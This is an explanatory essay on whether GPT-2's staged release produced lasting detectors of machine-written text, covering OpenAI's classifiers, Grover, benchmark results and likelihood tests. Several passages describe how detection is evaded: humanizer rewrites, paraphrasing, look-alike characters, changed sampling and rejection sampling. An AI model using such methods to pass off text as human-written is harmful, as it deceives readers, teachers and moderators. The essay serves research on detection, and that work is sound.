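# Did Early Access for Defenders Produce Lasting Defenses Against AI-Generated Text?

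## GPT-2's staged release and what defenders were given

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but decided that the strongest version wrote too convincingly to publish at once. Over the next nine months it released four versions, from weakest to strongest, a practice it came to call staged release. It did this partly to let researchers prepare defenses against machine-written text before everyone had the strongest version. Those defenses mostly did not last. The detectors that researchers built on GPT-2's writing lose much of their accuracy on text from newer models and on text that someone has reworded. Researchers can still build new detectors as new models arrive, but early access to GPT-2 accounts for only some of that ability.

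### Nine months, four models

The full GPT-2 model has about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and OpenAI trained it on the text of 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or a headline, it continued the text in the same style, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI estimated in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects that its training data covered heavily, such as Brexit, and that it could do poorly on technical subjects. It also made mistakes that few people would make, such as describing fires burning under water.

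OpenAI feared that people would use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It therefore released only the smallest version, without the training data or training code. OpenAI acknowledged that others could rebuild the full model, but expected the restriction to limit how many organizations would do so at first and to give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

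That first statement barely mentions detectors. OpenAI wrote that people should look for better countermeasures to fake content, both technical and non-technical, but it set no timetable for releasing the larger versions and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the stepwise plan in May, when MIT Technology Review reported that the company had revised its stance on withholding the model. From then on, OpenAI described each stage as time for people to study the models and their effects, and said that research on detection, bias and misuse would make it more confident about publishing the rest. The head start for defenders was therefore partly an afterthought, so GPT-2 is not a clean trial of the idea.

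| Month in 2019 | Newly public version | Share of full size | What else defenders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | a technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | a public dataset of outputs from all four sizes, and a baseline detector; for partners, the two larger models |
| August | 774 million | 50% | a technical report and a model contract for sharing unreleased systems |
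| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | a stronger detector, with its code and weights |

Older papers call the 124-million and 355-million models in the table "117M" and "345M" because OpenAI had miscounted their parameters, according to a note in its *gpt-2* code repository.

The release that mattered most to people building detectors came in May, when OpenAI published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding. Researchers could study the full model's output for six months before they could download the model. The dataset's documentation describes 250,000 documents from WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2, and 250,000 machine-written training samples from each model under each of two settings, or two million machine-written texts in total, plus smaller sets for checking results. OpenAI also included fake product reviews from a GPT-2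 model it had trained further on Amazon reviews. All of this was public, so people who wanted to evade detection got the same material on the same day.

OpenAI did not make staged release its regular practice. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, treats it as one of several experiments with new ways to share worrying research. For GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, OpenAI gave researchers and developers access through a platform.

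### Words, scores and thresholds

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The ship left the", it might give "harbor" 40% and "port" 30%, and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. A separate rule, called the sampling method, then picks the next token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

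The simplest sampling rule draws each word with the probability the model computed, so a one-in-a-thousand word turns up about once in a thousand draws. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely words; OpenAI used k = 40 for half of its machine-written samples. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, say 0.9, which leaves few candidates when a few words hold most of the probability and many when it is spread out. A user can combine any of these rules with a temperature T, which replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower one shifts probability from rare words to likely ones.

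These sampling choices leave traces that a detector can learn. People occasionally use unusual words, but a top-k generator picks only from its forty most likely candidates, so those words are missing from its text. OpenAI's baseline detector reached accuracies in the mid-90s on top-k text but only the mid-70s to high 80s on text from unrestricted sampling. Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, noted from earlier experiments that a detector trained on nucleus-sampled text does nearly as well on top-k text, while a detector trained on top-k text fails on nucleus-sampled text. Changing the sampling setting may therefore be enough to evade a detector trained on the wrong kind of text.

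A detector gives each text a score, and whoever runs it has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. In an example with eight texts, the four written by people score 0.05, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.70, and the four written by a machine score 0.30, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four machine texts, a true positive rate (TPR) of 75%, and one of the four human texts, a false positive rate (FPR) of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the FPR to zero but also lowers the TPR to 50%. A TPR is nearly meaningless without its FPR, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%.

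Researchers often summarize a detector with a number that does not depend on the threshold, usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human text. The eight texts above make 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and the machine text has the higher score in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide for a teacher, who has to pick one threshold and is responsible for the accusations that result. A detector with a good AUROC may still catch few machine texts at an FPR low enough for a school to accept.

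*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) compares detectors on five kinds of text and reports AUROCs ranging from perfect to worse than chance. A trained classifier scored 1.000 on every kind. A detector that worked from the events a text describes scored 0.577 on how-to articles and 0.385 on scientific abstracts. On the abstracts, when given one human text and one machine text, it usually rated the human text as more likely to be machine-written. The trained classifier held up at 95% when the texts were paraphrased but fell to 59% when an attack swapped letters for look-alike characters.

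### The four partners

In May OpenAI also began sharing the two larger models with outside groups in AI and security. By August it had named four research partners, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. All four were working on both the 774-million-parameter model and the full model, which was still three months from release. OpenAI wrote a non-commercial agreement for sharing models and published it for other organizations to copy. The Cornell researchers had early access under a non-disclosure agreement.

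Only one of the four institutions focused mainly on detection. Oregon developed "bias probes", which test for prejudice in the model's writing and have little to do with spotting machine text. Cornell studied the people reading that text.

Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people would believe GPT-2's news stories. They gave three sizes of the model the opening one or two sentences of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, had each write whole articles, and showed each reader either one of those articles or the original. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, a short account for the American Political Science Association, they report that readers found the smallest model's text much less credible than the original but rated the medium and large models' text about as highly. In August 2019 OpenAI reported a related figure: 72% of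 one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *Times* articles. A person had periodically picked which samples the readers saw, to imitate a disinformation team, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. That seems the right thing to measure for propaganda, though it probably overstates how credible the model's text would be without selection.

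A later Cornell survey compared the model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the gain of only 0.19 points from the last doubling in size as a reason to go ahead with the final release. The full study, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), whose third author was an OpenAI employee, concluded that people largely cannot tell machine text from human text, but that reading the fakes did little to change their views on policy. Kreps and McCain had argued in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that machine text might harm an informed public more than fake video, because people share so much text on messaging apps and social media. Their evidence suggested that it was more likely to confuse readers than to persuade them. Defenders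 could not rely on ordinary readers to recognize machine text, and would need other programs or trained investigators if it was to be recognized at all.

Middlebury's partner group was its Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, which tested how an attacker could use GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned the model for four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), training it further on a small collection of new text to shift its writing toward that material. They showed that the resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each position. OpenAI reported that detectors performed poorly on this output, but gave no figure. It added that automated detection could still give an expert reasonable suspicion that a group was generating its text by machine. Such a weak signal can help an analyst who follows one extremist forum for months,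 but not a filter that has to judge each message as it arrives.

The Middlebury result deserves more weight than its short write-up suggests, because people commonly fine-tune models with public weights for reasons unrelated to evasion. OpenAI had seen some evidence of the same weakness in its own tests by the time it released the dataset. So before the full model was out, defenders knew that a detector could fail even on GPT-2's own output once the model had been fine-tuned slightly.

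The Texas group's task was to measure how well statistical methods detect GPT-2's output after fine-tuning on specialized text, and how far detection transfers from one language model to another. Three years later Rodriguez and colleagues, most of them at the university's Applied Research Laboratories, published an experiment on detection after fine-tuning. They simulated an adversary who fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific abstracts, mostly biomedical, and generated fake ones. They also simulated a defender who had no access to that generator. As a substitute, the defender fine-tuned another copy of GPT-2 on a different collection of abstracts and trained a detector on its output.

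On a test set of 1,000 real and 1,000 fake abstracts, where guessing gives 50%, the best such detector reached 67% accuracy, even though the defender's texts were biomedical too. The experimenters then gave the defender 100 correctly labeled abstracts from the adversary's own field and trained the detector again. Accuracy rose to as much as 89%, and to 91 or 92% when the underlying model had first been trained on a lot of scientific prose. Adding more substitute data beyond about 1,000 samples instead reduced accuracy. With physics abstracts as the substitute, going from 1,000 samples to 10,000 lowered it by 22 percentage points.

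The original detector failed after a modest change in the generator's training data, but a hundred labeled abstracts were enough to repair it. The repair assumes, generously, that someone has found those abstracts, that an expert has labeled them without error, and that attacker and defender use the same size of the same model. Rodriguez and colleagues ran everything on the 355-million-parameter model, which anyone could download from May 2019 onward, and left GPT-3 to future work.

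### What OpenAI expected of detection

OpenAI's own forecasts for detection were pessimistic. In August 2019, it estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on a variety of generated text to be usable in practice. It put the accuracy of current methods in the low to mid-90s, with a further drop after fine-tuning. It also expected attackers to try different sampling methods, including rejection sampling, in which the attacker generates many versions and keeps only those that pass a test, such as getting past a detector.

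The difference between 95% and 99.9% accuracy matters when machine-written posts are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts on a social network were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 950 of them. It would also flag 4,950 of the 99,000 human posts, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. At 99.9%, it would catch 999 machine posts and wrongly flag 99 human ones.

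OpenAI released the full model in November with a detector that caught about 95% of its output, and wrote, "We expect that content-based detection of synthetic text is a long-term challenge." It called 95% "not high enough accuracy for standalone detection" and wanted people to combine the detector with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as which account posted a text and when. In its tests, OpenAI had found that larger models' writing was harder to classify, and it expected that trend to continue. It also found that detectors were more reliable when trained on larger models' output and on a mixture of sampling methods.

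OpenAI never promised a lasting detector. It is fair to ask whether the 2019 detectors lasted, but at least some people expected them to decline.

### Four tests of a lasting defense

"Durable" can mean several things, and a defense may be durable in one sense and useless in another. The tests that matter here come out of the problems that OpenAI and its partners ran into in 2019:

- The defense works on later models without retraining.
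- It survives people who are deliberately trying to get around it.
- It keeps false alarms low enough for the use someone has in mind.
- The people who need it can get it.

A detector that fails the first test may still be valuable if its makers can rebuild it quickly and cheaply for each new generator. That ability lasts only as long as somebody keeps paying for the data and the work, while a defense that keeps working unchanged needs no such upkeep. The Texas experiment found little continued protection from unchanged detectors but a good deal of ability to rebuild them.

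In 2019, defenders mostly had to imagine how someone would deliberately evade detection. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, which left defenders with no real attackers to practice on. Middlebury's propaganda and Texas's fake abstracts were simulations by the defenders themselves, and a real adversary may be lazier or much more inventive than a simulated one.

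Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem in long documents, because the errors add up. In a second experiment, Rodriguez and colleagues applied a detector that was 94% accurate on single paragraphs to whole scientific papers, to test whether each contained at least one machine-written paragraph. If the detector gives paragraph i a probability s_i of being machine-written, the probability for the whole paper is 1 − ∏(1 − s_i), which rises with every paragraph that looks even slightly suspicious. The method found nearly all of the 500 doctored papers, but the precision they report implies that it also flagged roughly four in five of the 500 untouched ones. A false positive rate of only 4% per paragraph would be enough to produce this result, since the chance of at least one false alarm in forty paragraphs is 1 − 0.96^40, or about 80%, if errors are independent. When the researchers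 ignored paragraphs under 1,000 characters, accuracy was 98% on papers written entirely by machine but 67% on papers with a single fake paragraph, of which the detector caught only 37%.

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on who is using the detector. An investigator looking for a lead can tolerate a rate that would be indefensible in a school, where each false alarm is an accusation against a student.

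Publishing a detector makes it easier to evade, because an attacker can test rewordings of a text on it until the score drops. OpenAI conceded when it published its detector that "this does let adversaries with access better evade detection", but judged that the benefit to research outweighed this drawback. Keeping the detector private would have protected it for longer, but teachers, editors and moderators would not have been able to use it.

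## The detectors built in 2019 and their accuracy on later models

OpenAI's 2019 detector is still free to download, so researchers have been able to test it on text from successive generations of language models. It remains very accurate on GPT-2's text, but its larger version detects about a third of GPT-4's text at a false positive rate of 5%.

### How a trained detector works

To train a detector, a researcher collects two sets of texts, one written by people and one by a generator, and labels each text with its origin. OpenAI's *gpt-2-output-dataset* supplied both sets for GPT-2. The two sets should be similar in subject and length, or the detector may learn to separate topics or lengths instead of human and generated text.

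The next step is to turn each document into numbers. The baseline that OpenAI released in May 2019 did this by counting words and pairs of neighboring words. It weighted each count by how rare the term was, a method called TF-IDF. In its simplest form, the value for a term is its count in the document times log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number containing the term. A word that appears everywhere gets a value near zero, and a rare name gets a high one. The program then combines the values x_i into a probability p that a machine wrote the document:

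p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ w_i x_i))

Training adjusts the constant b and the weights w_i to reduce the total penalty across all the training documents. The penalty for each document is −log of the probability the program gave to the correct label, so a machine-written text scored at 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total and one scored at 0.1 adds 2.3. Whoever runs the finished detector then picks a threshold for p.

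Clark, Radford and Wu, who documented this simple program for OpenAI, reported that under unrestricted sampling it was 88% accurate on text from the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% accurate on text from the largest. On top-k text the figures were 97% and 93%. Top-k text was easier to detect partly because it uses too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, since the generic word is usually more likely. Accuracy was about 15% lower on documents of 500 characters. It also fell from 92.7% to 70.2% on reviews from a fine-tuned GPT-2, although about half of that drop occurred because the reviews were shorter.

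For the stronger detector of November 2019, OpenAI replaced the word counts with RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. RoBERTa is an encoder, a type of model that turns a passage into a list of numbers rather than writing text. The numbers reflect how the words are used together, so the detector can pick up a clumsy sentence made of ordinary words. OpenAI added a classification layer, which applies the formula above to RoBERTa's numbers, and trained the whole network on labeled texts. It published a base version with 125 million parameters and a large version with 356 million.

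Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported about 95% accuracy in detecting text from the full GPT-2 model. Their test set had 5,000 web pages and 5,000 GPT-2 samples, each 510 tokens long (roughly 360 words). Accuracy passed 90% at around 70 words. Training on passages of random length considerably improved accuracy on short texts.

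### Training on one kind of GPT-2 text and testing on another

That 95% accuracy depended on the text the detector was trained on. Solaiman and colleagues trained twelve versions of the large detector, one for each combination of four GPT-2 sizes and three sampling methods, and tested each version on all twelve kinds of text. The table shows the pattern in four of these versions, with each cell giving accuracy on the smallest GPT-2 model, then the largest.

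| Detector trained on | Unrestricted sampling | Top-k | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M model, unrestricted | 99.2% / 85.0% | 88.8% / 50.2% | 94.8% / 56.1% |
| 774M model, unrestricted | 99.2% / 96.7% | 98.5% / 66.2% | 98.7% / 75.6% |
| 1.5B model, top-k | 50.5% / 50.2% | 99.3% / 99.1% | 68.6% / 73.3% |
| 1.5B model, nucleus | 96.7% / 94.4% | 97.1% / 96.4% | 96.9% / 96.0% |

The detector trained on the full model's top-k output was 99.1% accurate on other top-k output from that model and 50.2% accurate on its unrestricted samples. Half the test texts were human-written, so to score 99.1% on the top-k test, the detector must have correctly identified at least 98.2% of the human texts. If the human texts and the threshold were the same in both tests, it caught at most about 2% of the unrestricted machine text.

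A likely reason is that the two sampling methods depart from human predictability in opposite directions. Clark and colleagues noticed that, measured by GPT-2's own probabilities, its top-k text is more predictable than human writing and its unrestricted text is less predictable. A detector that flags overly predictable text will tend to pass text that is too unpredictable. Nucleus sampling lies between the two, which may be why training on it transferred best (the bottom row never falls below 94.4%). OpenAI trained the detectors it released on a mixture of unrestricted and nucleus samples.

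Detectors also mostly transferred better from larger models to smaller ones than the reverse. The accuracy of a detector trained on the smallest model's unrestricted text fell from 99.2% to 85.0% on the full model's text. Training on the 774-million-parameter model's text caused no loss of accuracy on the smallest model's, presumably because larger models make subtler mistakes that smaller models also make. Under the staged release, someone who had only the public model of February 2019 would have built a noticeably worse detector for the full model than someone with the samples that OpenAI published in May.

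All twelve kinds of text came from GPT-2, however, and all the human pages came from WebText, so the experiment could not show how well detection would work on text from a different generator.

### Grover's detection of its own articles

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI worked on the same problem in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). They built Grover, a generator with GPT-2's architecture, and trained it on 120 gigabytes of news to write articles from headlines. They then turned Grover into a detector by adding a classification layer, and reported that it recognized Grover's articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. They concluded that Grover itself was the best defense against the articles it generated, and used the result to argue for publishing generators.

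Those two numbers come from an uneven comparison, because the 92% detector had 1.5 billion parameters and its largest rival had 355 million. With 355 million parameters, Grover reached 79.5% on the largest generator's articles, compared with 70.1% for GPT-2 and 68.0% for BERT, an encoder similar to RoBERTa. This reduces Grover's lead from about twenty points to about ten. The 92% detector was also nearly identical to the generator, since both came from the same training run and differed only in how long they had trained. A defender facing an unknown adversary would seldom have a detector that matched the generator so closely.

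The experimenters trained each detector on 5,000 human and 5,000 machine articles, and reported its accuracy at the nucleus setting where it performed worst. When they left only 16 to 256 of the large generator's articles in the training set, accuracy stayed near 50%. Making up the shortfall with articles from the 355-million-parameter Grover raised it to about 78%. Articles from a weaker version of the adversary's model were therefore useful, but far from a full substitute for the adversary's own.

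Zellers and colleagues also suggested why a generator might be good at detecting its own text. Suppose nucleus sampling keeps the most likely words up to a total probability p. If the model's predictions are accurate, a human writer's next word falls inside that set with probability p, so the chance that all n words of a human article do is p^n. With p = 0.96, that is under 2% after only 100 words, whereas every word of the machine's article falls inside the set by construction. Only the generator can compute exactly where the set ends, so another model has to estimate it. An attacker can weaken this signal by raising p, but the text then drifts further from human language as it gets longer. Detection was hardest with p between about 0.94 and 0.98.

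OpenAI's results conflicted with part of this. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa consistently detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of equal size did. Their training set was much larger, and a detector trained on many examples may not need to resemble the generator as closely. On that evidence, having samples of the generator's text could matter more than having the generator itself.

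Grover also caught only a small percentage of the Middlebury group's fine-tuned propaganda. But it almost never flagged human text, so even one or two flags per hundred posts could be reason to suspect an account.

### The 2019 detector on GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) made the most careful measurement of how OpenAI's detector aged. Their benchmark, *RAID*, uses more than six million machine texts to test detectors without retraining them. They took about 2,000 human documents from each of eight domains, including news, recipes, poetry and Reddit posts, and had eleven models write a counterpart to each. They varied the sampling and altered the machine texts in eleven ways, such as deleting articles or swapping letters for look-alikes. For every detector, they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the human documents.

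Here is the share of unaltered machine text that five of the twelve detectors caught:

| Detector | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, large | 96.3% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| OpenAI 2019, base | 84.0% | 74.7% | 65.4% | 42.4% |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT | 36.7% | 54.2% | 66.1% | 30.0% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 38.8% | 70.1% | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| Originality (commercial) | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 89.9% |

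The large version of OpenAI's detector became less accurate with each successive model after GPT-2. The base version was less accurate than the large version on GPT-2 but more accurate on all three successors. Perhaps the large version used its extra capacity to learn the patterns in GPT-2's text more exactly, which didn't help on text from later models.

If newer text were simply harder to recognize, GPTZero should have found GPT-2 easy. It caught 97.1% of GPT-4's text and only 38.8% of GPT-2's. Some of that gap comes from the benchmark. Dugan and colleagues applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words, to half the GPT-2 samples, and could not apply it to the closed models. The penalty lowered detection by as much as 38 percentage points. But OpenAI's large detector faced the same GPT-2 samples and caught nearly all of them. Each program did best on the kind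 of model it had probably trained on. (Likelihood tests, which need no such training, carried over better to several of the newer models.)

In some cases, the detectors did far worse than their averages. On news articles, the base version of OpenAI's detector caught every GPT-2 text when the model always picked its most likely word, but only 6.7% of GPT-4's articles under ordinary sampling. It would have caught 5% by flagging texts at random. Detection also varied with subject matter, with the RoBERTa detector catching 41.5% of GPT-4's news and 25.2% of its Reddit posts.

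The large detector caught more of the machine texts after Dugan and colleagues made changes that should have disguised them. Its catch rate rose from 56.7% to 72.9% when they reworded the texts with T5, a language model of about the same age as GPT-2, and to 79.4% when they swapped in synonyms from BERT. Dugan and colleagues think both changes made the texts look more like the output of 2019-era models, which the detector had been trained to recognize.

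These figures are generous in one respect, because the experimenters could reset each threshold using labeled human documents from the benchmark itself. A teacher who downloads the detector has no such documents, only the score it prints.

### The 2019 detector beside commercial ones in 2025

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas tested the base version again, alongside three commercial detectors. They gathered 1,992 human passages: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They used only texts from before 2020, to be sure that people had written them. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a passage to match every human one in topic and length.

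The table gives the range of results across the four generators. The AUROC range also spans the six genres. The last column gives results for the same machine texts after StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer, rewrote them.

| Detector | AUROC | Machine text missed at an FPR of 1% or less | Missed after the humanizer, by genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.998–1.000 | 0.05–0.3% | 0–5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.984–1.000 | 0.4–14% | 2–21% |
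| GPTZero | 0.960–1.000 | 0.2–2.9% | 26–77% |
| OpenAI 2019, base | 0.396–0.785 | over 99% | 15–95% |

Under a stricter false positive limit of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of any generator's text, while OriginalityAI missed up to 23% and GPTZero detected no AI text. GPTZero's result reflects how its scores are distributed more than how accurate it is. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so users could not make it slightly more cautious. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was at most 2.5% in each genre and GPTZero's was at most 3.3%. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of these passages.

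The human passages came from well-known public datasets, and a vendor could have trained its detector on some of them, which would artificially lower its measured false positive rate. That would not explain the near-perfect results on machine text. Jabarian and Imas did not expect their ranking to last and called for regular retesting.

OpenAI's old detector did best on Amazon reviews, with an AUROC of up to 0.785. On news, it did worse than guessing for all four generators. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of the human passages as machine-written. Even when Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated human from machine text in each genre, it wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human writing.

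A false positive rate of 95% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's test, in which the detector was 95% accurate on an even mix of human and machine texts and so cannot have flagged more than about 10% of the human ones. The rate could have risen because the later human texts differed from the pages used in training. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a newer detector that scored almost perfectly on familiar text but confidently labeled most human texts as machine-written when the domain or the generator changed.

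Another possible explanation is that the detector's output was misread. It gives two probabilities, one for "human" and one for "machine", and reading the wrong one would produce a similar pattern. Switching them back would give a false positive rate of about 5%, close to OpenAI's original result, but the detector would catch under 2% of machine text, and its AUROC would range from 0.22 to 0.60. This is a conjecture, and the detector is useless on 2025 models under either reading. But the possibility of a misreading leaves open whether the detector now fails mainly by flagging human text or by missing machine text.

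Hugging Face, which hosts OpenAI's old detector, had already added a warning to the detector's model card. The warning strongly advises against using it on suspected ChatGPT text to make serious accusations of academic misconduct. The old detector is free, while the ones that worked in 2025 charged an average of about two to six cents per passage.

### OpenAI's second detector

OpenAI tried to replace its detector after ChatGPT appeared. Its *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (January 31, 2023) introduced a program trained on pairs of human and machine texts on the same topic. The machine texts came from many models, by OpenAI and others. OpenAI described the new program as significantly more reliable than the old detector on text from recent systems, implying that the old one had become outdated.

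On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the new classifier caught 26% of machine writing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 essays were machine-written, it would flag 52 of them and 72 of the human-written ones. OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, worse in other languages, and sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer when a text was unlike its training data. OpenAI also said people could edit machine text to evade the classifier. It withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, less than six months after launch, because of its low accuracy.

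OpenAI's 26% in 2023 is not comparable with the 95% of 2019, because the tests differed so much in difficulty. Still, OpenAI had four years of experience with detectors and at least as much access to ChatGPT as any outsider, so its poor result shows that access to the generator did not guarantee a usable replacement. Better detection was possible, however. By 2024, GPTZero detected over 97% of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's text in the RAID benchmark at a 5% false positive rate.

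### Why the old detectors decayed

A trained detector learns whatever separates the human and machine texts it was trained on, not what distinguishes machine writing in general. Some of those differences are specific to one model, one sampling rule or one collection of web pages. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the features most useful on familiar data were also the most likely to mislead when the domain, formatting or length changed. Retraining on more GPT-2 text would not have fixed this, because it would have fitted the detector more closely to GPT-2.

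Some of the patterns that made GPT-2's text detectable also faded in its successors. Dugan and colleagues measured how much each source repeated its wording, using a metric called Self-BLEU. Human text scored 7.6, GPT-2 23.9, GPT-3 13.6, ChatGPT 10.3 and GPT-4 9.4. A detector that relied on repetition would have had less of it to detect in each newer model. Chat models have patterns of their own, but a detector from 2019 was not trained on them. In RAID, detectors as a group identified text from chat models more easily than text from base models.

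OpenAI had expected detection to get harder as models grew, and within the GPT-2 family it did. Later evidence suggests that this trend matters less than how closely a detector's training data matches the text it has to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) compared detection scores with release dates for about 29 generators and found that newer ones were, if anything, easier to detect. It attributed this to the detectors' training data, which included plenty of text like that of the newer commercial models and little like that of small older ones. The result is evidence against the idea that new models are hard to detect just because they are new, but it doesn't show that progress in generators is harmless to detectors, because the test could not fully separate a model's age from its size and openness.

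If accuracy depends on how closely new text matches the training text, a detector should work best on generators that write like the one it was trained on. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found this correlation between similarity in writing and detector accuracy across pairs of models. It also found that Pangram, a current detector, rated 66% of GPT-5.4's scientific abstracts as fully human shortly after that model came out. A later version of Pangram did much better.

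A detector's catch rate can fall only modestly from one model version to the next. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) trained detectors on scientific abstracts that language models had rewritten. Detectors trained and tested on the same model version caught a median of 99.9% of these abstracts. When trained only on earlier versions, they still caught more than 85% for 18 of 20 versions, with a median of 95.4% among those 18. OpenAI's 2019 detector faced a much larger change, from a model that continued web pages to models trained to answer questions, and it received no new training examples.

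## Likelihood tests that need no training

Unlike trained detectors, likelihood tests need no examples of the writing they are supposed to catch. They rely on the probabilities that an existing language model computes for the words in a text. In 2024 the best of these tests caught over 90% of the text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 at a 5% false positive rate, far more than OpenAI's 2019 detector did. By 2026 the same test missed most of the text from some newer models.

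### Log-likelihood and perplexity

To score a text, a program runs a language model over it and records the probability that the model gave each word on the basis of the words before it. This scoring model does not have to be the generator. Take the sentence "The ship left the harbor" and suppose that, after "The", the scoring model gives 1% to "ship", 5% to "left", 50% to the second "the" and 40% to "harbor". The product of the four probabilities is 0.0001. Such products become unmanageably small in longer texts, so researchers add up the logarithms instead. The sum, here −9.2, is the log-likelihood, and the average per word is −2.3. Perplexity turns that average back into an ordinary number:

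perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)))

The perplexity of this sentence is 10, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. If the ship left the "fjord" instead, and the model gave that word a probability of 0.004%, the perplexity would be 100.

Machine text tends to have low perplexity because generators draw on a model's likely words, and many sampling rules discard the unlikely ones. People choose words to fit their meaning, and sometimes the right word is rare. When Dugan and colleagues scored documents in their RAID benchmark with the full GPT-2, the human documents had a mean perplexity of 21.2, compared with 13.4 for GPT-4's text and 9.3 for ChatGPT's.

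### Word ranks in GLTR

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is a visual aid for readers based on this idea. At each position, it ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely and colors the actual word by its rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. A long passage with almost no red or purple is suspicious. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, words outside the top 100 appeared about 2.4 times as often in human texts as in machine texts.

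Gehrmann and colleagues also tested whether word ranks could distinguish human from machine text without a human reader, using 50 articles from each of three human and three machine sources. A simple classifier that used only the share of words in each color band had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average word probability and 0.63 for word counts.

They then asked 35 students in a language-processing class to judge ten short texts, with 90 seconds for each group of five. The students were right 54.2% of the time on the first five, which had no coloring, and 72.3% of the time on the second five, which did. The colored round always came second, after a brief tutorial, so practice may account for some of the gain. The GPT-2 texts were also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely words and so helps the tool.

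When the GLTR paper came out in June 2019, the tool was already online and OpenAI was still withholding the two larger GPT-2 models. Gehrmann and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 to score samples that OpenAI had published from the largest. The small model and the samples were available to anyone, so this defense depended on the public part of the staged release and not on partner access.

They foresaw two weaknesses. An adversary could force a generator to pick unlikely words, though this would make the text somewhat less coherent. A generator may also be continuing an opening text that the detector can't see, which changes the probabilities of all the words after it.

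### Comparing a text with its alternatives

A fixed likelihood threshold applies the same cutoff to a children's story and a chemistry abstract, although one is far more predictable than the other. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead compared each text with slightly altered copies of itself. They reasoned that a generator's text sits near a local peak of the generator's probability function, so almost any small change makes the text less likely. Changing a human text may make it more or less likely.

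DetectGPT makes about 100 copies. In each, it blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and T5, a model that fills in gaps, supplies replacements. The score is

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃) over the altered copies x̃

divided by a measure of how much the copies vary. On news articles from GPT-NeoX, a public model with 20 billion parameters, this raised the AUROC from 0.81 for the best earlier likelihood test to 0.95. On Wikipedia-style passages from the same model, it managed only 0.79, against 0.76.

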